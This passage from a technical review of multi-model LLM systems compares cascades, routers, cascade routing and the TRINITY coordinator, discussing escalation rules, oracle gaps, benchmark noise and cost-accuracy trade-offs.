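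p2 − p1 > c

This has the same form as the router's rule for two models, except that it leaves out the weak model's price because that money has already been spent.

Most cascades use only p1, or some measure of the weak model's confidence as a proxy for it. Suppose the weak model has a 50% chance of being right on one query and the strong model has a 90% chance, while on another query both have a 30% chance. Escalating gains 40 percentage points on the first query and nothing on the second. A cascade that relies on the weak model's confidence escalates the second query before the first.

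Confidence works as well as the full rule if it ranks the queries in the same order as p2 − p1. This happens, for example, when the strong model is equally reliable on every query, since p2 is then constant. A strong model that is nearly always right nearly meets this condition.

Relying only on the small model's confidence can work poorly when the larger model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues built a cascade of image classifiers in which the small one was trained on all the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They trained the larger one on all the dog pictures, which cover 119 categories, and on a varying share of the other pictures. When that share was 100%, the small classifier's confidence worked about as well as a rule that also used the larger one's confidence. When it was 4% or 2%, the small classifier's confidence did clearly worse, because it was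 low for many pictures that were not dogs, and the cascade sent them to a model that was even worse at classifying them.

Two other conditions cause the same problem. If some of the labels are random, neither model can predict them, so the cascade runs the larger model for a guess no better than the first. If the mix of categories changes after training, the weak model's confidence may no longer match its accuracy, while the larger model may do better on the categories that were rare in training.

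Calling the strong model to find p2 would defeat the purpose of a cascade, so Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the difference, and so how much escalation would help, from the weak model's probabilities for all the categories. This improved results in all three conditions, but the network could also overfit. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other pictures, its advantage became harder to predict, and a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units fitted the training examples but failed on new ones.

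Those experiments used image classifiers. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested similar scores on eight LLMs and five benchmarks covering mathematics, exam questions, factual recall and programming. Two of the nine scores, each using a different kind of input, predicted whether the current model was right. Another two used the same inputs to predict how much the next model would improve on it. With either kind of input, predicting the improvement gave better two-model cascades on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.01 to 2.67 percentage points. This modestly supports the optimal rule. On two benchmarks, the best of all nine scores was the weak model's average certainty about each token it wrote.

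Across all the scores, Bouchard's two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model that the same budget could buy. These averages include many budgets too small to pay for the most accurate model on every query, so they do not mean that cascades beat that model by as much. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model added at most 0.43 points on average and usually reduced accuracy slightly.

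The 1,000-query example helps explain why. Escalating 350 queries at random would give 770 right answers on average, 150 fewer than the good check. The good check escalates 270 of the weak model's failures, 165 more than the 105 expected from random escalation. But it also escalates 50 queries that the strong model gets wrong, 15 more than the 35 expected at random, which reduces the gain from 165 to 150. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for the next, so a cascade that uses a score that mainly measures difficulty escalates many queries that no model in the pool can answer.

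Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores that ranked a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 63% to 80% for the observed scores. When the simulated scores reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model became worthwhile on four of the five benchmarks, adding 0.44 to 1.07 points. When the simulated scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, the gain disappeared, even though the scores were just as good at detecting the current model's errors.

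### Cascades with reasoning models

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) found that on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query as ordinary LLMs and took up to ten times as long, but made far fewer errors. A cascade could in principle save a lot of money, but Zellinger and Thomson asked what the extra mistakes would cost.

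In the 1,000-query example, the poorer check saves 12,000 units compared with using the strong model alone but produces 35 more wrong answers. The saving is worth having only if a wrong answer costs less than 12,000/35, or about 343 units, which is the price of 17 calls to the strong model. If such a call costs one cent, the break-even point is 17 cents per wrong answer.

Zellinger and Thomson measured results of this order. They placed each of three ordinary LLMs in turn ahead of Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, and used the ordinary model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct as the score. If waiting cost nothing, using Qwen3 alone was generally better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. If waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $1,000. They estimate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs between $100 and $1,000, and advise using the most powerful available model for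 most serious work.

The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B in front did much better than the other two. It beat Qwen3 alone in most of the cases Zellinger and Thomson examined, including some in which a mistake cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B made a better first stage than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, even though it solved fewer of the problems, because its self-checks caught its wrong answers more reliably. This suggests that the best first model in a cascade need not be the best solver for its price. However, Zellinger and Thomson also used Llama 3.1 405B to grade every answer, which may have made its self-checks look too accurate. They expect the effect to be small, since the grader had the reference answer and the self-check did not.

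*System Switch* (2026) reports a larger gain from a fast decision model backed by a reasoning model. Escalating the 30% of decisions about which the fast model was least confident raised accuracy from 56% to 75%, compared with 69% for the reasoning model alone. The margins of error overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate than the reasoning model. When the second model answered without reasoning, it tended to make the same mistakes as the fast one, and the advantage over random escalation fell by about half. The reasoning model wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, making it far too slow for a system that had to decide every half second.

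*When to Think Deeply* (2026) makes the general case for waiting until there is a quick answer to check, because in mathematics its content and format can show that it is malformed or doubtful. A router has to choose without this information. Some of the information may be available sooner. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a small classifier reads a model's internal activations before the model has written anything and predicts whether it will succeed. Sending the doubtful queries from a mathematics model to a reasoning model matched the reasoning model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. Because this system chooses before any answer exists, it is a router with access to the weak model's internals, although the paper calls it a cascade.

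*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a model instead hand over partway through a chain of reasoning, which avoids the computation needed to finish a hopeless attempt. The signal is again the model's uncertainty, and the paper acknowledges that a model can be confidently wrong.

### Combining a router with a cascade

An ordinary cascade has to start with the weak model even when a query is obviously beyond it. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) introduces cascade routing, which removes this restriction.

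Before each step, the program considers every set of models that includes the ones it has already called. It estimates how good the best answer from each set would be, adds up the cost of the models in the set, and picks the set with the highest value of quality − λ × cost. If that set contains models that have not yet answered, the program calls the cheapest of them, revises its estimates using the answer, and repeats the calculation. It stops when no larger set has a higher value. A pool of k models has up to 2^k such sets, so the program discards any set containing a combination in which one model costs more than it adds.

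In one of the paper's examples, the weak model costs 0.5 and has an expected quality of 0.5, while the strong model costs 1 and has an expected quality of 0.8. If λ = 0.1, the strong model alone is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the weak model alone 0.45, and running both about 0.65. The program therefore starts with the strong model, but it can still try the weak one if the estimated quality of the strong model's answer falls to 0.1. If λ = 1, cost matters far more, and the program starts with the weak model, as an ordinary cascade would.

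Dekoninck and colleagues also prove when a fixed threshold is as good as their method. Among other conditions, the expected quality of the remaining models must be the same for every query. A pool of specialists does not meet this condition, which is close to the one that Jitkrittum and colleagues found for confidence.

The method needs two estimates of quality, one made before a model answers and one made afterwards. Calling a model just to check its answer is worthwhile only if the second estimate is much better than the first. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on tasks where one estimate, the other or neither was accurate. The table gives average quality, as a percentage, over a range of budgets.

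| Strategy | SWE-Bench, ten models | Mathematics and code, Qwen models | Multiple choice, Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix of single models | 40.5 | 45.2 | 74.3 |
| Router | 40.5 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 38.5 | 47.0 | 74.8 |
| Cascade with revised estimates | 53.2 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Cascade routing | 54.1 | 58.2 | 75.5 |

SWE-Bench tests whether models can fix reported bugs in real software. The bug reports gave almost no indication of which model would succeed, so the router did no better than a random mix. Running the benchmark's tests on a proposed fix showed whether it worked, and the strategies that used this information well gained almost 14 points.

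In the mixture of mathematics and code, some models specialised in one subject and some in the other. The router was given the benchmark each question came from, which made it easy to choose a model in advance. Judging the finished answers was hard, and cascade routing did exactly as well as the router. On the multiple-choice questions, the quality estimates made before and after answering were both poor, and no method helped much. Across all the tasks with poor estimates, cascade routing led by at most 1.2 points.

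The fixed-threshold cascade did badly on SWE-Bench even though its check was perfect. The tests can only pass or fail, so a threshold either accepts every answer or keeps calling models until an answer passes. The cascade cannot stop early on a bug that none of the models can fix.

### When checking is easier than solving

A program can test a proposed software fix without understanding the software, by running the fix and comparing the output with the expected output. This is the best case for a narrow coordinator, because the checking program can be tiny however difficult the repair is. However, somebody has to supply the tests, which contain the knowledge needed to judge the fix. Dekoninck and colleagues used the benchmark's own grading tests, which a developer with a new fault would not have. They argue that writing a test to reproduce a fault is often easier than fixing it. That is plausible,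 but such a test may still miss some bad repairs.

FrugalGPT's headlines task is different because it has only four possible answers. A perfect scorer could solve it alone, since a developer could have it score each label and keep the one it accepted. DistilBERT did not need to be that good, but its success may show that a small model with enough graded examples can learn most of a simple task. It doesn't show that checking is easier than solving. FrugalGPT's savings were smallest on the two datasets with free-form answers, which fits this explanation, although the models and prices also differed between datasets.

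There is usually no test for open-ended advice, and no short list of possible answers. Suppose someone asks an LLM whether to accept a job abroad, and the reply is clear and sensible but leaves out a tax that would take a third of the salary. Nothing in the text reveals the omission, so the checker has to know about the tax already, and therefore needs at least some of a good adviser's knowledge. Graded examples help less than with headlines, because the next question may depend on a different fact, and experts may disagree about the grades.

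*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) describes a way to judge answers without an answer key. Several small models answer the same query, and the cascade escalates if their answers differ in meaning. Comparing the answers requires understanding language but no knowledge of tax. This method works if the models make different mistakes. If they have all learned from similar text and leave out the same tax, they will agree, and the cascade will accept the wrong answer.

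A developer could instead ask a strong LLM to judge each answer. Reading an answer can cost less than writing one, so this might still save money. But the coordinator would then contain a model with broad knowledge, and its escalation rule would be narrow only in that its output is a yes or a no.

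## Why do routers save money but seldom beat the best single model by much?

To beat the best single model, a router has to find queries on which that model fails and another model in the pool succeeds. Lu and colleagues tested how well 21 routing methods do this, using five benchmarks, pools of 9 to 112 models and six ready-made encoders. They set λ to 0 so that price played no part in the choice.

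On average, the best method on a benchmark scored only 0.22 percentage points higher than the fifth best. Statistical tests found no significant differences among the top five, which always included the nearest-neighbour router. Yet even the best combinations of method and encoder scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle router. Lu and colleagues call this the routing plateau.

Routers sometimes barely beat the best single model. On RouterBench, two methods scored exactly 80.27% with several different encoders, which suggests that they sent every query to the same model. The best of the 21 methods averaged 80.39%, only 0.12 points higher. On EmbedLLM, which has 112 models, the best method beat the best single model by about seven points but fell about 30 points short of the oracle.

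Saving money is easier because the choice of model usually makes no difference, as in the invented workload of 1,000 queries. On the four benchmarks other than EmbedLLM, 64% to 78% of the queries were answered correctly by at least half of the models in the pool. Routers can gain little accuracy on such queries, and the best routers were already within 2.8 to 5.7 points of the oracle on them.

### What the routers had learned

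Most of the oracle's lead comes from queries that few models can answer. In the nine-model benchmark they built, Lu and colleagues called a query hard if at most three models answered it correctly. The nearest-neighbour router picked a successful model for 34% of these queries, while a random choice could have succeeded on up to a third. Across the five benchmarks, hard queries made up 8.5% to 43% of the total but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

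The routers chose much the same models for hard queries as for other queries, favouring those with the best overall record. Successes on hard queries were spread more evenly across the pool of models. Lu and colleagues concluded from this pattern that routers mostly learn which models are stronger overall.

This would explain why such different methods end up with nearly the same score. Two routers could disagree about which model to use on as many as 70% of queries. But for a typical pair, the disagreement affected the result in only 10% to 23% of those cases. In the rest, both chosen models succeeded or both failed. When the choice did matter, each router picked the successful model about as often as the other.

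*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the answers of 33 models on 21 datasets and tested ten routing methods in two settings. The first setting had 20 small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and ignored cost. The second had 13 flagship models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, at very different prices. The routers learned from 70% of the queries, and the table gives their average accuracy on the rest.

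| Policy | 20 small models, 15 datasets | 13 flagship models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle router | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The fourth row shows what a person could achieve by looking up the best model for each dataset and using it for every query from that dataset. The best router came within 1.2 points of this in both settings. The router's input didn't include the dataset's name, but the router could usually have inferred it from the query, since a programming exercise looks nothing like a medical exam question. Li and colleagues suggest that much of routers' gain comes from telling such broad domains apart.

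The best router in the flagship setting was Avengers-Pro, which sorts queries into 64 clusters. GPT-5 was the best single model overall and on seven of the ten datasets. Avengers-Pro did slightly worse than GPT-5 on all seven, so its whole advantage came from the three datasets on which another model was better. On SWE-Bench, the set of software faults, GPT-5 fixed 16.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 35.3%, and the router fixed 35.2%. That dataset accounted for 1.85 points of the router's 2.62-point lead over GPT-5 in average accuracy.

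Some results suggest that routers can also learn finer differences between models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Avengers-Pro scored 57.6%, three points more than any single model. But like the routers that Lu and colleagues tested, it did badly when few models could answer correctly. For 11.9% of the test queries in the small-model setting, at most three of the 20 models gave a correct answer. A clustering router of the same design picked a successful model for about a quarter of these queries, compared with at most 15% for random choice.

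Avengers-Pro also shows that routing has much more room to save money than to raise accuracy. The operator gives accuracy a weight between 0 and 1, equivalent to 1 − λ.

| Policy | Average accuracy | Cost compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers-Pro, weight 0.35 | 60.4% | 11% |
| Avengers-Pro, weight 0.65 | 66.2% | 70% |
| Avengers-Pro, weight 0.80 | 67.9% | 83% |
| Avengers-Pro, weight 1.00 | 68.6% | 106% |
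| GPT-5 for every query | 66.0% | 100% |

The same router can cut costs by almost a third with no loss of accuracy, or by nearly 90% with a loss of 5.6 points. If its operator ignores cost, accuracy rises by only 2.6 points and the system becomes more expensive than GPT-5. Some of the savings come from queries that a cheaper model answers better. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-235B scored about six points higher than GPT-5 at less than 1% of the cost.

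These figures are slightly too favorable, because Li and colleagues picked the cheapest setting that matched GPT-5 after seeing the test results. An operator would have to choose the weight beforehand. Other routers did much worse. The commercial router OpenRouter could call GPT-5 among many other models, but it averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets it could attempt, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 alone.

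### One model for each type of task

If routers mostly recognise types of task, a developer could replace the router with a table listing which model to use for each type. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested this with 14 models available in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The test covered seven types of task: factual knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, extracting data from documents, calling software tools, declining to call a tool when none was suitable, and programming. Lee put 14 questions of each type to the models in Korean, English and Hindi, making 294 in all.

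Every model answered every question twice, and Lee counted a model as correct only if it was right both times. By this rule, the best single model got 245 questions right and missed 49. Other models got 29 of those 49 right, so a router could add at most 29 correct answers.

Choosing the best model for each type of task recovered 21 of the 29 questions. Seven of the eight it missed were programming questions. Choosing separately for each language recovered two more, which left six for a more sophisticated router to recover.

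The table that Lee adopted has one entry for each combination of task type and language. Routing with it got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. The table was 57% cheaper and required no training and no model to run before each query. Software that assigns tasks of a known type could use such a table directly, but a general chatbot would still need a way to recognise the type of each request.

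The gain in accuracy is less certain than it looks, because Lee chose the table's entries and scored them on the same 294 questions. Suppose 14 equally good models each get 85% of the questions right and their failures are independent. Someone who picks the top scorer for each of the seven types after seeing the scores will seem to beat the best single model by about 15 questions, by luck alone. Real models fail on many of the same questions, so luck would add less. Still, a fair test would choose the entries on some questions and score them on others.

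When Lee repeated the whole test with identical settings, 5.37% of the 4,116 scores changed from right to wrong or the reverse. A single question decided which model ranked first overall, and five different models ranked first depending on the scoring method and the language. Each type of task came from a single source, so the table may have matched models to the style of a particular dataset and might not work for programming or mathematics in general.

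The saving is better supported, because the cost of running all the models changed by only 3.8% between the two runs, far less than the difference in cost between the table and the best single model.

Lee's result is also hard to reconcile with the *LLMRouterBench* averages. In Lee's data, choosing by task type closed 72% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. In Li and colleagues' data, choosing the best model for each dataset closed only 22% of that gap with small models and 16% with flagship ones. Lu and colleagues likewise found large gaps within single domains, with the best router trailing the oracle by 6.5 points in mathematics and 15.6 in reading comprehension.

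Part of the difference may be that the questions were easier for Lee's newer models. The best one got 83% right, which left few failures to explain. Lee's rule was also stricter, since a model had to be right twice, while Li and colleagues counted the oracle as right whenever any model gave a right answer. The more models there are, the more often one will be right by luck.

### How much of the gap is luck?

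An LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get a question right once and wrong the next time. This randomness inflates the oracle router's score, because the oracle chooses after every attempt has been graded. Suppose nine models each have a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. At least one will be right 96% of the time, so the oracle scores 96%. A real router has to choose beforehand, so it can average no more than 30% even with exact estimates of every model's chances, and the 66-point gap is due entirely to luck.

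Researchers disagree about how much of the published gaps between routers and the oracle is noise. Lee cites work that samples the models' answers repeatedly to separate the lasting advantages of specialist models from noise in single answers. If much of the gap is noise, the oracle is a misleading target and routers are closer to their true limit than they seem.

Lu and colleagues argue that noise explains only a small part of the gap between the oracle and the best router. They had each of their nine models answer the 5,000 test questions ten times and counted a model as correct on a question if most of its ten answers were right. The oracle's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, which narrowed its lead over the best router's original score of 68.4% from 14.3 points to 13.3.

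This check would cut the oracle's score from 96% to about 35% in the example with nine models that are right 30% of the time. In the experiment, the score fell by only one point, which shows that its models were much more consistent. Lee's data also suggest consistent models, because requiring two right answers instead of one reduced the number of questions that routing could improve by only two, from 31 to 29. However, Lee had set the models to be as repeatable as possible.

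A router may not be able to gain the remaining 13.3 points. Lu and colleagues applied the majority rule to the oracle but kept the router's original score. The rule might have raised that score too, since it counts a model that is right seven times out of ten as right every time. It also still gives the oracle too much credit. If the most reliable model for a question is right six times out of ten, the oracle gets full marks, but a router that picked that model would succeed only 60% of the time. A fairer ceiling would use the most reliable model's success rate on each question.

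Repeating the test does not remove another kind of luck. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. A model that does not know an answer may choose the same letter every time for reasons unrelated to the science, and that letter may happen to be right. If 20 models each settled on a letter at random, at least one would be right on 99.7% of questions. In *LLMRouterBench*, the best small model scored 59% on GPQA and the oracle scored 97%. Some of that difference must be knowledge, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

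Guessing matters far less in programming, where the answer has to pass tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the oracle beat the best small model by only 12 points. But on SWE-Bench, where models repair software faults instead of answering multiple-choice questions, it beat the best flagship model by 31 points. So real differences between models probably account for a good part of the gap, even if the oracle's score overstates it.

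### Would a more capable router choose better?

Whatever the true size of the gap, routers may fail to close more of it because they are too small to understand the queries well enough. Another possibility is that the queries don't contain the information needed to choose the best model, in which case a more capable router would do no better than a simple one. Only the first explanation gives a reason to want a more competent coordinator.

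Lu and colleagues tried to improve eight of their routers in three ways. They increased the training data from 23,027 queries to 302,371, replaced an encoder of about 110 million parameters with one of about 340 million, and trained the encoder itself instead of leaving its weights fixed. Together, the three changes raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average.

| Change | Average gain in percentage points |
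|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 |
| More data | 0.47 |
| Training the encoder | 0.42 |
| More data and training the encoder | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

The improved routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle on average. When one model answered a query correctly and another did not, they scored the correct model higher 68% of the time, compared with at most 67% for the routers without these improvements and 50% for chance. A nearest-neighbour router with the extra data and the larger encoder, but no training of its own, had the same average accuracy as the improved routers.

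But these experiments provide little evidence about highly capable routers. The largest encoder Lu and colleagues trained had 340 million parameters, and the largest they used had half a billion. Most of the models in their pool were hundreds of times larger. Tripling the size of a small encoder may change little, even if a far larger one would detect things that both small ones miss.

Li and colleagues' clustering router scored 71.9% with the small models when it used its usual encoder, which has 7 billion parameters. It still scored 71.0% with an encoder of 22.7 million parameters, about 300 times smaller. Two other routers lost 0.3 and 2.2 points from the same change.

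They also tested MODEL-SAT, which joins a 7-billion-parameter encoder to an LLM of similar size and trains both to choose among the models. With about 14 billion trained parameters, this router was larger than any of the 20 models it could call. It scored 71.88%, while the clustering router, which has no trained parameters beyond its ready-made encoder, scored 71.94%. RouterDC, with about 7 billion trained parameters, scored 61.3%, well below the best single model. These results agree with those of Ong and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter Llama router often did no better than a small scoring formula.

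The available evidence counts against the idea that size alone holds routers back, but it isn't conclusive. Li and colleagues had to rebuild the core of MODEL-SAT because its developers had released only part of the code, and they trained it on about 8,000 queries. Lu and colleagues found that more data and a trained encoder together helped more than the sum of their separate gains. A router built on a large LLM might need hundreds of thousands of graded queries before its size made a difference. Neither group tried that combination or tested a frontier model as the router.

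*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) explains why failed routers cannot settle the question. It distinguishes the oracle's lead over the best single model from the lead that an ideal router could achieve using only the query. The ideal router knows each model's chance of success given the query and picks the model with the highest chance. It does at least as well as the best single model and no better than the oracle. No router that uses only the query can beat it. But researchers can measure only the routers they build, so they do not know how far those routers fall short of the ideal one.

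Suppose 100 queries look alike to a router. Model A answers 70 of them correctly, and model B answers 60, including 18 that A gets wrong. The router sends everything to A and scores 70, while the oracle scores 88. If the 18 queries that need B have nothing in common, no router could score above 70. If all 18 concern events before 1900, a router that learned this pattern could also score 88. The first router scores 70 in both cases, so we can't tell from its score which is true.

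In their own experiments, Shihab and colleagues tested routers on four benchmarks, using eight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The best router beat the best single model by 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle's lead over that model. Each benchmark had 200 to 300 questions, too few to be sure of such small gains. After adjusting for the number of routers compared, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out that the best router gained nothing, although they did rule out that it had captured the oracle's whole lead.

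Another reason to doubt that general competence would help much is that choosing a model requires knowledge of the models more than knowledge of the subject. A chemistry professor could answer most exam questions in her field and say which were difficult, but she would not know which of nine LLMs was about to confuse two similar compounds. To predict that, she would need a record of their past mistakes and some pattern in it. Her understanding of chemistry might help her find a subtle pattern, but if the mistakes were haphazard, a simple table of past results would work as well as her expertise.

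A very capable router would also defeat the purpose of routing. If a router has to work out most of an answer to predict which model can produce it, it has already done much of the computation that routing was meant to avoid. Lu and colleagues suggest instead showing the router part of a model's attempt, which would make it more like a cascade.

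## Can a small selector run multi-step work by leaving the planning to a stronger model?

A coordinator that can only choose from a short list can still get a task divided if one option is to ask a strong model for a plan. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, tested this approach. Like a router, its coordinator only selects, but it does so up to five times per question. Before each selection, it reads everything written so far, then chooses both a model and the kind of work that model should do.

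The pool has seven entries: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open-weight ones, two of which are the same model with and without reasoning. At each turn, the coordinator picks one entry and assigns it one of three roles. A Thinker analyses the state of the work and returns a plan, a decomposition or a critique. A Worker acts on the task and produces a derivation, code or a number. A Verifier judges whether the current solution is correct and complete, and either accepts it or requests a revision. The system sends the chosen model the question, the transcript and a short prompt for its role, then appends the reply to the transcript. The run ends when a Verifier accepts the solution or the run reaches its turn limit.

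Each turn, the coordinator chooses one of seven models and one of three roles. That gives 21 possible decisions, or about 4.4 bits of information. Over five turns it supplies at most 22 bits, less than it takes to store three letters of text. Everything else in the transcript comes from the user, the fixed prompts and the models in the pool.

### Who divides the task

Xu and colleagues illustrate the system with a problem about depreciation, the fall in an asset's recorded value over time. Over three turns, the coordinator calls a Thinker, which breaks the problem down, then a Worker, which does the calculation, and then a Verifier, which checks the answer and identifies edge cases.

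For example, suppose a firm buys a van on 1 October for $40,000, expects to sell it after four years for $8,000, and wants to know how much depreciation to record by the end of December. The Thinker's plan might be to subtract the resale value from the price, spread the difference evenly over four years, and count only the months since the purchase. The Worker follows this plan and gets a difference of $32,000, which is $8,000 a year, or $2,000 for three months. The Verifier checks that the part-year amount is right and accepts the answer.

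In this run, the coordinator only outputs three pairs, each made up of a model and a role. It doesn't need to work out that the resale value is subtracted from the price. At most, it has to detect that a question has no plan yet, that a plan is ready to carry out, or that an answer is ready to check. The pool can do some of this too, because a Thinker may also specify the next role. Xu and colleagues write that "the coordinator itself need not be as capable as the underlying agents".

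TRINITY decomposes work more loosely than *E³-Orch*, where the orchestrator gives separate subtasks to separate models. In TRINITY, the plan stays in the transcript, every later model reads all of it, and a single Worker may carry out every step. If the Thinker omits a step, the coordinator cannot add it, so the system depends on a Worker or a Verifier to detect the omission.

### Reading a decision from a small language model

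The coordinator is built on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters. As Qwen processes the transcript, it computes a hidden state for each token, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the token in its context. TRINITY multiplies one of these lists by a grid of 10,240 trained weights, called the head. This produces ten scores, one for each of the seven models and three roles, and TRINITY doesn't use any text that Qwen writes.

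Xu and colleagues also trained 9,216 parameters inside Qwen. A grid of weights in a neural network can be written as a rotation, a set of stretches and a second rotation, and they adjusted only the stretches in one layer. In total, they trained 19,456 parameters, about 0.003% of Qwen's size. The rest of the coordinator's language ability comes from Qwen's pretraining.

TRINITY relies heavily on that pretraining because its head can only use information that Qwen has already computed. The result also depends on which token's hidden state the head reads. It normally reads the next-to-last token's. When Xu and colleagues used the last token instead, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 70.44 to 64.66, a larger drop than from removing all three roles. They explain that the last token is often just an end marker, which carries little meaning.

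### Training by evolution

Training has to find good values for all these numbers from very little feedback. A run may involve five LLM calls, but it ends in a single success or failure, which doesn't show which choices mattered.

The labels that most routers learn from would take too many LLM calls to collect for multi-step work. Collecting them for a single choice of model took 147,000 calls, because seven models each had to answer about 7,000 questions three times. Xu and colleagues calculate that labelling every five-turn sequence of models and roles would take more than 80 billion calls.

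Xu and colleagues used sep-CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that needs no labels for individual choices. The search starts from one setting of all the trained numbers, the parent, and makes about 32 copies with small random changes to every number. Each copy coordinates 16 runs, and its score is the fraction that end in a right answer. The search averages the best copies, giving more weight to higher scores, to produce the next parent. It also adjusts a separate step size for each number, so some can vary more widely than others. One round takes about 512 runs, and the budget for a whole search is between 1,500 and 40,000 runs.

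REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did much worse than the evolutionary search with the same number of runs. It uses each success or failure to estimate how every parameter of the coordinator should change, but each parameter affects the outcome so little that the estimate is mostly noise. After training with REINFORCE, the coordinator still called the seven models almost equally often, and the system solved 25% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 61% after the evolutionary search.

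Xu and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the coordinator, prompting it to choose a model and a role at each turn. It averaged 53.76 in their results table and 64.14 in their text, both well below the 70.44 of the evolved coordinator, which is built on a tiny model. They report that Gemini struggled to keep track of the properties of seven models and chose inconsistently. This fits the earlier point that choosing a model depends more on knowing the models than on knowing the subject. However, the small coordinator had thousands of training runs to learn about the models, and Gemini had none. The comparison would be more informative if Gemini had received a record of each model's past results.

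### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The four training benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, MMLU, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and RLPR (reasoning questions from general domains). On separate test questions, TRINITY did better than every other multi-model method that Xu and colleagues tried and any model answering alone. They report that it made 21.9% fewer errors, on average, than the second-best approach. The gaps in accuracy are smaller when measured in percentage points. On MATH500, TRINITY made 11.76% fewer errors than the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored 88.0% to Gemini's roughly 86.4%.

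TRINITY scored close to an oracle router for the same pool on three of the four benchmarks. The plain routers that Lu and colleagues tested scored at least ten points below their oracles. But TRINITY can do more than choose among finished answers. If a Worker makes a mistake, a Verifier can point it out and another model can correct it.

The coordinator also transferred to four unseen benchmarks without retraining. It scored 50.00% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 46.67% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 76.82% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.25% for Gemini. It led on MT-Bench by 9.60 to 9.37 and tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on BigCodeBench, a programming test. These margins are small, and the AIME lead amounts to one problem out of 30, but no single model in the pool did as well across all four benchmarks.

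The best-known result is a score of 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5 alone, 67.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sakana AI's website summary, *Trinity*, describes the score as a record at the time of publication. For this test, Xu and colleagues removed the limits on answer length they used elsewhere. The test has 175 problems, so the lead over GPT-5 is about four problems.

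Most of that lead seems to come from the extra turns. TRINITY scored 82.3% with a maximum of two turns, slightly below the 83.8% GPT-5 scored alone, and 86.3% with a maximum of six. Xu and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the system does more than naive routing. But GPT-5 might also have scored higher with several attempts at planning, solving and checking its own work.

### What the roles and the choice of model contribute

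Xu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each one mattered. They ran these tests under the original limits, so the LiveCodeBench scores are lower here.

| Version | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.46 | 88.00 | 91.56 | 40.72 | 70.44 |
| No Thinker | 57.80 | 86.20 | 92.75 | 38.00 | 68.69 |
| No roles | 58.28 | 82.00 | 91.64 | 36.15 | 67.02 |
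| GPT-5 in every role | 59.54 | 75.66 | 90.74 | 37.87 | 65.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role | 46.51 | 83.05 | 79.41 | 43.00 | 62.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in every role | 39.09 | 82.25 | 88.23 | 34.90 | 61.12 |

The Thinker breaks the task into steps, and removing it lowers the average score by 1.75 points. The loss is largest in programming, at 3.7 points, or about six problems. On MMLU the system did slightly better without a Thinker, which is plausible because there is little to break into steps in a multiple-choice question about a fact. Removing all the roles lowers the average by 3.4 points. Using one model throughout lowers it by at least 4.5, so the choice of model affects the average more than planning does.

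These figures probably understate the value of planning, because a Worker can still break the problem down before solving it when the Thinker is removed. The figures also don't separate the effect of decomposition from that of the Thinker's other jobs, such as criticising a partial solution.

A more serious gap is that none of these versions uses a fixed order of roles. A program that always called a Thinker, then a Worker, then a Verifier would not have to learn when a plan was useful. If it scored about 70, the small coordinator's contribution would be limited to choosing models. The MMLU result suggests that leaving out the Thinker helps on some questions, but Xu and colleagues don't report how well the coordinator has learned when to do so.

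### Task recognition again?

Routers get much of their advantage from recognising the type of task, and the hidden states in TRINITY's coordinator contain the information needed to do the same. Xu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which draws straight boundaries between groups, to identify which of four benchmarks a question came from using those hidden states. It was right every time, compared with a quarter of the time for random guessing. They consider this a key reason that such a small head is enough.

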